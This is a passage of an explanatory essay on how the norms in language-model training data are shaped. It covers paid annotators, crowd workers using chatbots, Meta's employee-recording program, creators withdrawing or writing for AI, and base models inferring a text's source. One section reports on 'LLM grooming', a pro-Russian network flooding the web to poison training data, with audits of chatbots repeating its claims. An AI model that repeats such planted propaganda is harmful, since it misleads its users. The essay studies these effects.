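Another problem, Pęzik and colleagues point out, is that paid writers now have to learn the style of chatbot answers, which has become a recognizable kind of language. A skilled annotator may therefore write in a way that hardly anyone did before chatbots existed.

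### What changes when people write for a dataset

The clearest measured differences between natural and commissioned material mostly concern style. In Polish etiquette, for example, the first line of an email after a greeting and comma should start with a lowercase letter. Pęzik and colleagues found that real emails followed this rule inconsistently, as did early PLLuM models. Fewer than 100 well-written examples were enough to make the models follow it, though later preference training sometimes brought back English punctuation. The real emails are better evidence of how Poles write, while the commissioned ones better reflect how careful Poles think one should write. The same gap can exist for rules that matter more.

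Paid writers also develop habits that help them get through the work. One example comes from *language inference*, where a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves the question open. To build a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write a sentence of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple program only the workers' sentences, without the captions. It still identified which kind each sentence was about 67% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. One clue was that workers often used words like "nobody" to make a sentence false.

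Such habits, which researchers call *annotation artifacts*, aren't evidence of what the workers valued, but they could still affect a model's moral advice. A demonstrator answering her fortieth question about honesty might fall back on a stock phrase, and the model would learn to use it whenever honesty came up.

People also ask different questions when they already know the answer. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, compared a keyword search of Wikipedia with a search method that a model had learned. For questions people had typed into Google, the learned method led to the right answer 33% of the time and the keyword search 27%. For questions written by annotators who had the relevant passage in front of them, the learned method led to the right answer 20% of the time and the keyword search 33%. This is probably because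 annotators borrowed words from the passage, which made it easy to find with a keyword search. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this may not explain the whole reversal.

The subjects of these questions can reveal something about values, while their wording is a matter of style. People search for things they want to know, but an annotator may ask about something only because it was in the passage. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the tasks people want help with. About 57% of their customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, the tasks that public research datasets focus on because they are easy to grade.

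*How to find trouble in communication* (Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) tested whether the same features of speech, such as melody and rhythm, could reveal emotion in recordings of actors and of people who believed they were talking to an automated telephone service. The closer the situation was to real life, the less reliable those features became. Actors try to make anger easy to recognize, much as teachers try to make their aims easy to infer, while real callers may be trying to hide their anger.

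The actor and the caller differ mainly in how they express anger, since they could disapprove of the same things. But keeping one's temper with a stranger is also a norm, and recordings of actors performing anger would contain few examples of people following it.

### Human answers that people didn't write

Companies that pay for human demonstrations sometimes get text written by a language model instead. Crowd workers can earn more by working faster, which gives them a reason to use a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarize research abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a program that detects synthetic text.

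A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30% when workers got no instructions about language models. The researchers roughly halved that share by asking workers not to use the models and by making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste. Both estimates date from 2023, when chatbots were newer and much weaker, so the share could be higher now, though it could be lower among salaried annotators, such as PLLuM's, whose colleagues review everything they write.

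Quality checks may make the problem worse. In the follow-up, the answers workers produced with language models were good but unusually similar. When the researchers asked workers not to use the models, the summaries contained fewer of the important keywords. A reviewer who approved the best summaries might therefore reward workers who used a language model.

Summaries of abstracts involve few moral choices, so these studies don't show how chatbot use affects the values expressed in paid answers. But if a third of the paid answers about a lost wallet came from a chatbot, the answers would probably vary less than the workers' own opinions. A demonstrator who pastes in an answer from another company's chatbot could also pass on the norms its developers wanted, and her employer may record the answer as human judgment.

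### Recording people at work

Companies can avoid some of these problems by recording people while they do their ordinary jobs. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would use software to record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. The company wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, to do things like use dropdown menus.

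Meta's employees knew that the company was tracking their mouse and keyboard use to train AI agents. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, quotes a memo inviting staff to help the models "simply by doing their daily work". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees couldn't opt out on their work laptops, though Meta did not use the tracking software in Europe because of privacy and labor protections there.

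The employees knew about these recordings but were presumably just trying to get their work done, so the behavior was neither recorded unknowingly nor performed. The data also avoids much of the reporting bias in text, because the software recorded every time an employee opened a dropdown menu, which few people would write about.

Still, the recording gave people reasons to change their behavior. When employees worried that the tool could capture Gmail, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, suggested it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. Anyone who took this advice left an ordinary part of their day out of the record.

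Some employees also feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that would replace them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company confirmed plans to lay off 10% of its workforce the same week that news of the tracking broke. Players in Treiman's ultimatum game gave up money to teach an AI well, but employees who expect an AI to take their jobs have a reason to teach it badly. It is unclear whether any Meta employees tried to do so.

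*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that, after weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. This would have protected some of their privacy but made the data less representative. People would be most likely to pause before opening their immigration documents or credit card details, so the data would include few examples of how they handle sensitive information.

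Meta then suspended the program after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the suspension on June 22. The program was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard, and Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. It has indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, so the data would then come only from people willing to be recorded.

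OpenAI instead asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, such as code and presentations, along with the original requests, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which cites Wired. The company also gave them a tool for removing private information.

The contractors knew what the files were for when they uploaded them, but many had presumably made them without a machine learner in mind. A presentation from 2019 could therefore be an unwitting record that someone later chose to show a machine. Few people would choose a presentation that went badly, so the collection could give an idealized picture of office work even if every file was authentic.

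### Can a performance become ordinary?

Meta's program lasted only about two months before the suspension. If it had continued, employees would probably have stopped thinking about some of what it recorded. The German hospital staff seemed to pay little attention to the dispensers that counted each use, and few people could spend all day thinking about how they move a mouse.

Messages are different, because an employee can easily complain about her manager on her own phone instead. After a year of this, she might do it without thinking. She would then not be performing for anyone on the work computer, but the complaints would still be missing from it. People who get used to a recorder can act more naturally around it while still keeping some things away from it out of habit.

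For paid demonstrators, practice may even strengthen the performance. PLLuM's annotators had weekly meetings and regular feedback from reviewers. After enough meetings and feedback, an annotator could probably write neutral answers about coffee and tea without checking the guidelines. Writing that way would have become normal for her at work, but the answers would still follow the project's norms rather than her own.

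Commissioned demonstrations and unprompted writing could eventually become alike. Treiman's participants spent only a few minutes training an AI, yet they were still turning down low offers days later. Someone who spends months writing hedged answers about ethics might likewise begin to hedge in her private messages. Those messages would then record, without her knowing it, habits she had learned while teaching a machine.

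## How do authors and artists respond to learning that models train on their work?

A novelist may find out that models train on her work years after her book came out, whereas a paid demonstrator knows from her first day that a machine will learn from what she writes. The novelist could carry on as before, publish less, try to keep her work out of training data, or start writing with models in mind. If she stops publishing, later models will have no new work of hers to learn from, and if she writes for models, they will learn from performed demonstrations.

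### Carrying on

Many people carry on as before because they don't know about the training. There seems to be no good survey of how many know. In ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, Sarah Gilbert, a Reddit moderator who studies online communities at Cornell University, says the vast majority of people have no idea. Pinar Yildirim, a Wharton professor, gives a similar opinion in Knowledge at Wharton's *Who Benefits in the Deal Between Reddit and OpenAI*. Both were guessing in 2024, and more people have probably heard since then.

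People who know about AI training may not change their behavior. In Treiman's consent experiment, participants who agreed to AI training without reading the details behaved much like those who had heard nothing about it.

For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2025), Gero, Desai and colleagues interviewed 33 creative writers in the United States and Canada, including novelists, poets and fan fiction writers. Whenever these writers mentioned an "audience" or a "reader", they meant people. The researchers didn't compare anyone's writing before and after they learned that models train on such work, but writers who still picture only human readers have little reason to write differently.

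The writers had various reasons for doing little about it. Some couldn't see how their work mattered among so much other text. One novelist called their contribution "a little drop of water in a huge ocean." Others thought that all writers learn from each other and were fairly relaxed about a model doing the same. A third group objected but saw no way to act. One novelist emailed their agent after finding their work in Books3, a collection of pirated books that companies had used for training. The agent had received the same email dozens of times that week and knew of no way to opt out.

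Authors' next books don't show who approved of the training, who didn't care and who had given up. Opposition is common. According to *FicSim* (2025), which describes a collection of fan fiction for researchers, 96% of authors in an Authors Guild survey opposed AI training on their work without their consent. The guild surveyed its own members, who are more likely than the average blogger to earn money from writing. The survey figure doesn't show how many of them published less as a result.

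### The photographers who uploaded less

The strongest evidence that people withdraw comes from photography. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied Unsplash, a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 nature photos that companies could use to train AI. It announced the release on its blog and emailed blog news to users who hadn't unsubscribed. Photographers weren't paid and couldn't opt out, though they could delete their photos or accounts.

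Luck played a large part in whose photos ended up in the set. Unsplash searched its database for nature photos that its editors had featured and took the first 25,000 results, without specifying how to sort them. Many other photos met the same conditions but were left out, so Peukert and colleagues could compare 8,298 photographers who had at least one photo in the set with 3,754 who had narrowly missed out.

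The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends for 18 months before the release. Afterwards, the affected photographers uploaded about one photo a month fewer than the comparison predicted, a fall of nearly 40%. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the affected accounts had gone, compared with 3.8% of the others, according to the main regression (one passage in the paper reverses the rates). The affected photographers mostly withdrew by not adding new photos rather than by deleting old ones. Their existing photos were slightly more likely than the comparison group's to still be online.

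The comparison is flawed because people with more photos were more likely to have one in the set, even though the photos themselves were chosen at random. Before the release, affected photographers uploaded about 3.4 photos a month and the others about 1.3. If both groups had grown bored with Unsplash and halved their uploads, the affected group would have dropped by 1.7 photos a month and the other group by 0.65. That difference of about one photo is the size of the reported effect.

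Peukert and colleagues ran several checks that make this explanation less likely. Their results broadly held up in a model based on percentage changes, though that model was sensitive to a few very active photographers. They also followed 1,084 people who had accounts on both Unsplash and Instagram. Affected photographers in this group cut their uploads to Unsplash but not to Instagram, so they hadn't lost interest in sharing photos. The reaction is probably real, but I would not rely heavily on the 40% figure.

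Photographers who had more to lose reacted more strongly. Those with professional equipment uploaded about 1.2 fewer photos a month, compared with 0.7 for the others, and those who advertised that they were available for hire uploaded 1.6 fewer. The effect also grew from about 34% to 49% after August 2022, when the release of Stable Diffusion let people generate images on an ordinary computer. These photographers were probably protecting their income, since someone who mainly disliked having her work recorded would have had as much reason to leave in 2020. Consistent with this, professionals complained in forum comments collected by Peukert and colleagues that Unsplash was devaluing their work, while one self-described semi-hobbyist was happy to have a way to publish for free.

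The researchers also compared the keywords of each new photo with those of photos already on the site to see whether the photos themselves had changed. They measured *variety* by how much a new photo differed from the older ones on average, and *novelty* by how few older photos closely resembled it. Relative to the comparison group, the affected group's new photos became about 5% more similar to the older ones on average, and the number of close matches rose by 14–29%, depending on how close a match had to be.

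But these changes mostly disappeared when the researchers compared each photographer's new photos with their earlier ones. Individual photographers kept taking much the same kinds of pictures, but the collection changed because some cut back more than others. Similarly, a forum could become harsher or more uniform because of who stopped posting, even if none of its members changed their minds.

### From photographs to writing

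Photographers' reactions are an imperfect guide to how writers would react. Photographers can lose sales to an image generator, whereas someone who posts advice about lost wallets was never going to sell it. Photographers could also look through the published set for their own pictures, while a forum member can rarely find out whether a model trained on her posts. Taking pictures elsewhere is also easier than leaving a conversation. The study's measures don't transfer well either, since the keyword "forest" describes what is in a picture, not the photographer's norms.

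Professional authors resemble the photographers more closely. A romance novelist told Gero and colleagues that she had asked her financial adviser how soon she could retire, because she expected AI to make it harder to earn a living. A poet who had made $20 from poetry in their whole life felt ambivalent. If a company asked for consent, the poet would still hold some pieces back until they had got the value out of them. If many writers did this, the data they agreed to share would contain more old work than new, and a model might learn opinions they had since abandoned.

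One essayist had a related worry about writing they published during their gender transitions. They were comfortable with people finding it online, where readers could see when it was written. But they feared that a model would strip away this context and that someone could use the result against their community. Authors with this worry may withdraw the writing that is most candid about how a person's values change.

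### Why Stack Overflow lost a quarter of its posts

Programmers have also stopped contributing to the web in large numbers, but mostly for another reason. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, posts fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on the site had fallen by about 25% after six months, relative to its Russian-language version, a Chinese programming forum and two mathematics forums.

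The simplest explanation is that people asked ChatGPT instead. The mathematics forums on the same network as Stack Overflow help to test this. Their members had about as much reason to resent AI training, but ChatGPT was then bad at advanced mathematics and couldn't replace the forums. Posting there did not fall in the same way. On Stack Overflow, posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT had more code to learn from. In a survey of developers, those who used ChatGPT were slightly less likely to contribute every week than similar developers who didn't.

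*Good Question!* (2026) cites further work that found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, where social ties are stronger. Anger about training would presumably have affected Reddit too. People may have kept posting there because they enjoyed the company, which is harder for a chatbot to replace than code is.

Resentment may still explain some of the decline. Experienced Stack Overflow users cut back more on answers than on questions, and people who answer strangers' questions for free aren't looking for help they could now get from ChatGPT. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less rewarding as fewer programmers used the site. Some users may have disliked working unpaid for an AI company. The study has no data on users' motives, so it can't separate these reasons.

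Whatever the reasons, the public record lost some of its ordinary conversation. Votes on posts hardly changed, so there is no sign that the remaining posts were worse. But when a beginner asks a chatbot instead, there is no public reply from an expert, whether patient or dismissive. The conversation has only one human participant, and a company keeps it in private logs.

### Deleting posts and opting out

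Stack Overflow faced a protest over AI training, but it came later and was much smaller. After the company announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to delete their old answers. The company suspended their accounts, citing terms that give it a permanent license to everything users post. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the Associated Press that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, as ABC News reported. He had an interest in making the protest sound small, and most of those 100 million presumably read answers but don't write any. Even so, a few hundred people can't account for the loss of 20,000 posts a week.

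Other longtime forum users rewrote their old posts as gibberish. Techzine doubts that deleting posts would keep them from AI companies, which might already have a copy. A successful deletion would therefore affect only data collected afterwards. It would also remove useful, years-old answers, since newcomers have little to delete.

Some creators withdraw from platforms that might train models on their work. *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (2023) mentions one programmer who began taking projects off GitHub, a site for sharing code, fearing that GitHub would use them to train its coding assistant. Peukert and colleagues describe artists leaving Instagram for platforms that promised not to use their work for AI. Over 1,000 musicians released a silent album to protest a British proposal to let AI companies use copyrighted work without permission.

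Authors can also state their objections in advance. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, notes that self-published authors can print a notice in their books refusing consent to AI training, but that companies are unlikely to respect it. All the writers in the study supported the lawsuits against AI companies. Lawyers for Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, have argued to the US Copyright Office that fan authors should be able to opt out.

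Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, found that the people who built a popular dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images had included a great deal of material despite visible objections. Among samples from the 50 websites that supplied the most, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit *scraping*, the automatic copying of web pages. At least 122 million samples in the whole dataset carried a copyright notice.

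Website owners write the terms, so the 60% doesn't measure how many creators object. Reddit doesn't let companies copy its content in bulk without approval, but it sells access to Google for $60 million a year and to OpenAI for an estimated $70 million, according to CJR (2025). These deals cover members' posts whether or not the members want models to train on them. If AI companies obeyed every website's terms, their data would depend on which owners were willing to sell, and authors' wishes would still have little influence on it.

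### Writing so that models will learn

A few writers, the best known of whom is the economist Tyler Cowen, have decided to publish more because of AI. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, Cowen (2025) recommends writing for AIs to supply information they lack and correct them where they seem to be wrong. He uses language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects others to do the same, so he thinks changing a model's answers even slightly will increase a writer's influence on people. He also hopes for a kind of immortality, in which his descendants could ask a model what he thought.

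Cowen suggests being nice to AIs too, in case they have picked up the human habit of returning favors, though he admits that this is conjecture. He also advises people to keep AIs in mind when speaking, since AIs now take notes at business meetings. If many people followed this advice, meeting transcripts would become less like behavior recorded unknowingly.

In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern warns that people who don't write are erasing their values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website in training data, and he fills his published code with explanations and examples so that models will become more useful to him. He also thinks now is an especially good time to write, partly because others are "opting-out and going dark". If he is right, authors who keep writing online gain a little influence whenever another author withdraws.

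Cowen and Gwern both want models to know them well, but this can lead to two kinds of writing. Cowen tells writers to let AIs know what upsets them and what they treasure. Doing this honestly would be something like a pedagogic demonstration, in which a writer gives a clearer version of values she already has. The American Scholar reports that Gwern expects future AIs to recreate people from their writing, and quotes his suggestion to write as "the persona you'd like to become", which would be an idealized demonstration.

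Writers may also change their style. The American Scholar reports that public relations specialists advise clear structure and plenty of headings so that chatbots pick up the text. Cowen argues that writers can leave out background that AIs already have, which would make the text harder for people to follow. Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, disagrees with most of this. He recommends writing more and avoiding paywalls, but he sees no evidence that flattery or a special style works, and tells people to write as they normally would.

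Some of the creative writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed also liked the idea of influencing models. A novelist who had never used one said, "I've had an influence on the way this machine thinks", and thought this might be their place in history. Two writers from underrepresented racial groups wanted to contribute because models needed more diversity. Concern about representation can also lead authors to refuse. A Black writer feared that models would blend everyone's work into a supposedly universal art, to the benefit of white people.

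In October 2025, The American Scholar wrote that not many people were writing for AI yet. Astral Codex Ten expresses doubt that their work changes how models behave.

### Propaganda for machine readers

Governments can publish far more text than any blogger. In 2024, a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, or nearly 10,000 a day. Its main aim was apparently to get them into the training data of language models, a tactic that researchers call *LLM grooming*. If so, the articles are performed demonstrations, although their producers seem to care more about which claims a model repeats than about how it behaves.

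An early audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. More recent audits produced very different figures, largely because they asked about different things. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52% directly rebutted them. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites about 70% of the time. But the researchers deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower.

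The newest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), concerns Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and analyzed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants that search the web. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English answers and 4.0% of their Latvian answers. An assistant can cite a source in order to refute it, so these rates don't measure how often the propaganda persuaded anyone. The rates didn't rise as the election approached. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants find sources.

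Propagandists can therefore get their material into chatbots' answers, particularly in Russian and on obscure topics. But these audits are much better evidence that propaganda reaches chatbots through search than that it has changed what models learn in training.

Developers can also remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the network's, and filtered its Russian text with particular care. If filters like these also catch sincere posts by ordinary Russians who agree with their government, the model would learn less about what those people value.

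### Who is left to learn from

Even a few people could change the mix of authors. Suppose each of a forum's 100 members writes ten posts a year. Ten members quit because they object to AI training, and five others decide to write for models and triple their output. The forum still gets 1,000 posts a year, but 150 of them are now written for models.

The tone might shift too. Writers like Cowen are friendly toward AI and state their principles openly, while those who leave may care more about consent and credit. A model trained on the forum could then underestimate how many people think you should ask before using someone's work. But people who object to AI training often say so loudly and in public before they leave, which could lead the model to overestimate that number instead.

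Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, or whether either has changed the norms that people express online. The Unsplash researchers compared keywords, the Stack Overflow researchers counted posts and votes, and the interviewers recorded what 33 writers thought. To detect a change in norms, researchers would need to compare what similar people wrote about similar situations before and after they learned about the training. Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to assume that models now learn different norms from web text than they did before.

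## What norms do models learn from text whose authors did not have them in mind?

The text used to train a base model includes sermons, court reports, advice columns and anonymous confessions, and their authors disagree about what to do with a lost wallet. A sermon continues differently from a confession, so a model predicts better if it can distinguish between kinds of text. The norm it expresses therefore depends on the prompt and is not simply an average of the authors' opinions.

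### Two settings, two norms

Suppose that half of the training passages about found wallets come from a newspaper advice column and half from an anonymous confession forum, and that every passage ends with a verdict on keeping the cash. Only 2% of the column's verdicts excuse keeping it, compared with 40% of the forum's.

The probability that a model's continuation will excuse it is a weighted average over the settings the prompt could have come from:

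P(verdict | prompt) = Σ P(verdict | setting, prompt) × P(setting | prompt)

The last factor is the weight of each setting, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(setting | prompt) = P(prompt | setting) × P(setting) ÷ Σ [P(prompt | setting′) × P(setting′)]

A setting gets more weight if it is common in the training text and if passages from it often begin like the prompt. For simplicity, suppose the opening words affect the verdict only by revealing the setting.

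| How the prompt begins | Share of column passages that begin this way | Share of forum passages that begin this way | Weight on the forum | Chance that the continuation excuses keeping the cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I found a wallet with $80 in it." | 10% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| "Dear Margaret," | 60% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| "Throwaway account, because my sister reads this site." | 0.2% | 20% | 99% | 40% |

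The model is the same in all three rows, but it would seem strict about money to someone who tried only the second prompt and fairly relaxed to someone who tried only the third. The 21% in the first row means that if the developer samples continuations at random according to their probabilities, about one in five will excuse keeping the cash. It doesn't describe the column or the forum, or mean that the model gives a lukewarm verdict.

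Training favors this behavior over predicting a fixed average. Under the −log p formula for pretraining, a model that always put the chance of an excuse at 21% would receive an average penalty of about 0.51 per verdict, while a model that identified the setting correctly would average about 0.39.

Several weak clues can together be as informative as one strong one. If a phrase is three times as common on the forum as in the column, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the forum by three, and seeing three such independent phrases multiplies them by 27. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Under its assumptions, the weight on the right component of the mixture approaches 1 exponentially fast as examples accumulate, and faster when the components differ more.

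The mixture account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and Liang, 2021). Xie and Liang reasoned that documents tend to keep to one subject and style, so a model must infer something about the whole document to predict its next word. They proved that this can explain learning from prompts when the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, and they reproduced the effect by training small models on artificial text. Real web text is much messier, and no engineer gives a real model a list of settings, so the formula is best taken as an approximate description of what a model does.

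*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models, trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, whose output depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt was a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", both models continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented contradictory population figures. When the prompt was "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice that didn't mention any ethnic group.

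These are single samples, and the first prompt was close to a request for prejudice, so they don't show how often the models express it or whether it dominates the rest of what they write. But they do show why a harmless answer to a neutral prompt is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned an ugly norm.

This variety can be useful. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models are better suited than models with later training to simulating people's opinions by generating text, but warns researchers to check the results against real surveys. One reason may be that a chatbot's later training favors one speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and later training as selecting and refining an assistant from among them.

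### Where a text comes from

People usually know whether they are reading an encyclopedia or a joke, but developers normally give a model text without its source, so the model has to infer the source from the words. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of supplying the source. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name in front of each document. They left it out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work without it.

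The researchers then generated 4,096 passages from each model, with and without Wikipedia's address at the start, and used a program to score their toxicity. When given the address, the model trained with website names produced passages several times less toxic than those from an ordinary model given no address. The address also reduced the toxicity of the ordinary model's passages, but by less. That model had never received website names as labels, but it had presumably seen Wikipedia's address inside other pages and could associate it with a certain kind of writing.

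Toxicity is close to a norm, because an encyclopedia's editors don't allow insults and some message boards do. Giving the model a website's address changed which of these norms it followed, without any further training, and also affected its accuracy. On a test of common sense, the model trained with website names got 54.7% of questions right with no address, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 60.9% with that of a trivia site. Even made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com could improve accuracy.

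When Gao and colleagues replaced the website names with meaningless codes during training, the codes worked too, which suggests that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. A follow-up, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), also found that models trained this way are easier to steer, but did not establish why website names improve performance. Knowing a page's topic or format did not seem to be the reason. Both studies used small models by current standards, and neither examined honesty or fairness.

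A cue about the source can also affect how much a model absorbs from a text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with made-up names for famous people. A definition in the training text might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and a separate question and answer might say that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

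The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without any questions that could reveal whether the definitions were true. The model later answered questions about the new names better if their definitions carried the tag that had been reliable before, although nobody had told it that one tag was more trustworthy. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

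The effect was small but consistent, and larger in bigger models. As expected, it disappeared when the tags stopped predicting which definitions were true. When the researchers asked directly who a name referred to, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one, which remains puzzling. All of the data was artificial, so it's unclear how strongly the subtler signs of reliability in real text affect models.

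Chatbots differ in how much they respond to explicit claims about a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied the source's stated accuracy. Google's Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that models followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

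Models may be worse at judging reliability for themselves. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that all the models it tested preferred information with a named source to information without one. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

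These experiments concern facts, and a source can be reliable about facts such as the capital of France without being a good guide to what we owe strangers. Still, they suggest a problem for bloggers who want to teach future models. A post that opens by addressing future AIs is easy to distinguish from other text. A model could learn to write like that post when given a similar prompt, but still predict wallet stories from other wallet stories. If so, Goedecke's advice to write as one normally would is sound, because a story that resembles other wallet stories is more likely to affect how the model predicts them.

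### A model from 1930

Researchers can be certain that very old text wasn't written for language models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on works from 1930 had expired.

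Some later text slipped into the training data. An earlier version of Talkie identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as the president in 1936, and the current version has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Causes of such leaks include modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library records. The writer of a modern introduction probably wasn't thinking about language models either, but may have held modern views about the book.

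Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of Talkie on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues hope that such pairs will show how much of what researchers believe about language models is really about the web. They released the twin on talkie-lm, the project's download page, for controlled comparisons, but they did not compare the two models' values.

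The closest thing to such a comparison uses a different modern model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. They had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete each one with a verdict and a reason. The models gave opposite verdicts on 10 of the 12. Talkie's completions called spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and predicted that interracial marriages would be unhappy.

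The researchers deliberately picked contested subjects and weren't trying to measure how far the two models disagree in general. They chose candidates for four of the sentences from survey questions on which public opinion had changed most. Questions about returning lost property or keeping promises might have produced far more agreement.

The models also completed the sentences under different conditions. In early trials, 94 of 300 answers from GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts. Avoiding a side is itself a difference in norms, but it resembles the neutrality that companies ask paid demonstrators to show, and GPT-5.5 may well have learned it after pretraining. If so, the comparison partly measures the effect of OpenAI's later training rather than the effect of web text.

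When the researchers sampled each of Talkie's completions 25 times, they got verdicts on both sides about euthanasia and spanking. The mixture account predicts this if the training text contains both views and the sentence doesn't indicate which kind of author is writing.

Talkie's verdicts are hard to check against what people thought in 1930, because national polling had barely begun. For the eight sentences based on Gallup questions, Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls, which date from the 1930s to the 1960s. The verdicts matched the polls on five. Coin flips would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the model reflects public opinion of the period.

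People can nevertheless take Talkie's answers as evidence of what people in the past valued. In the main experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, they rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Talkie's users often asked it about women, immigrants and racial minorities, presumably because they expected old attitudes to stand out there. What they read about those groups may have lowered their opinion of how kind people were in general. Yakura and colleagues warn that a model like Talkie extends what people wrote and preserved, and shouldn't stand in for a person from 1930.

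### Who got into print

If researchers gave the same moral questions to Talkie and its twin, any difference in their answers could come from the century between them, since attitudes to married women's work changed for reasons unrelated to computers. It could also come from who was able to publish.

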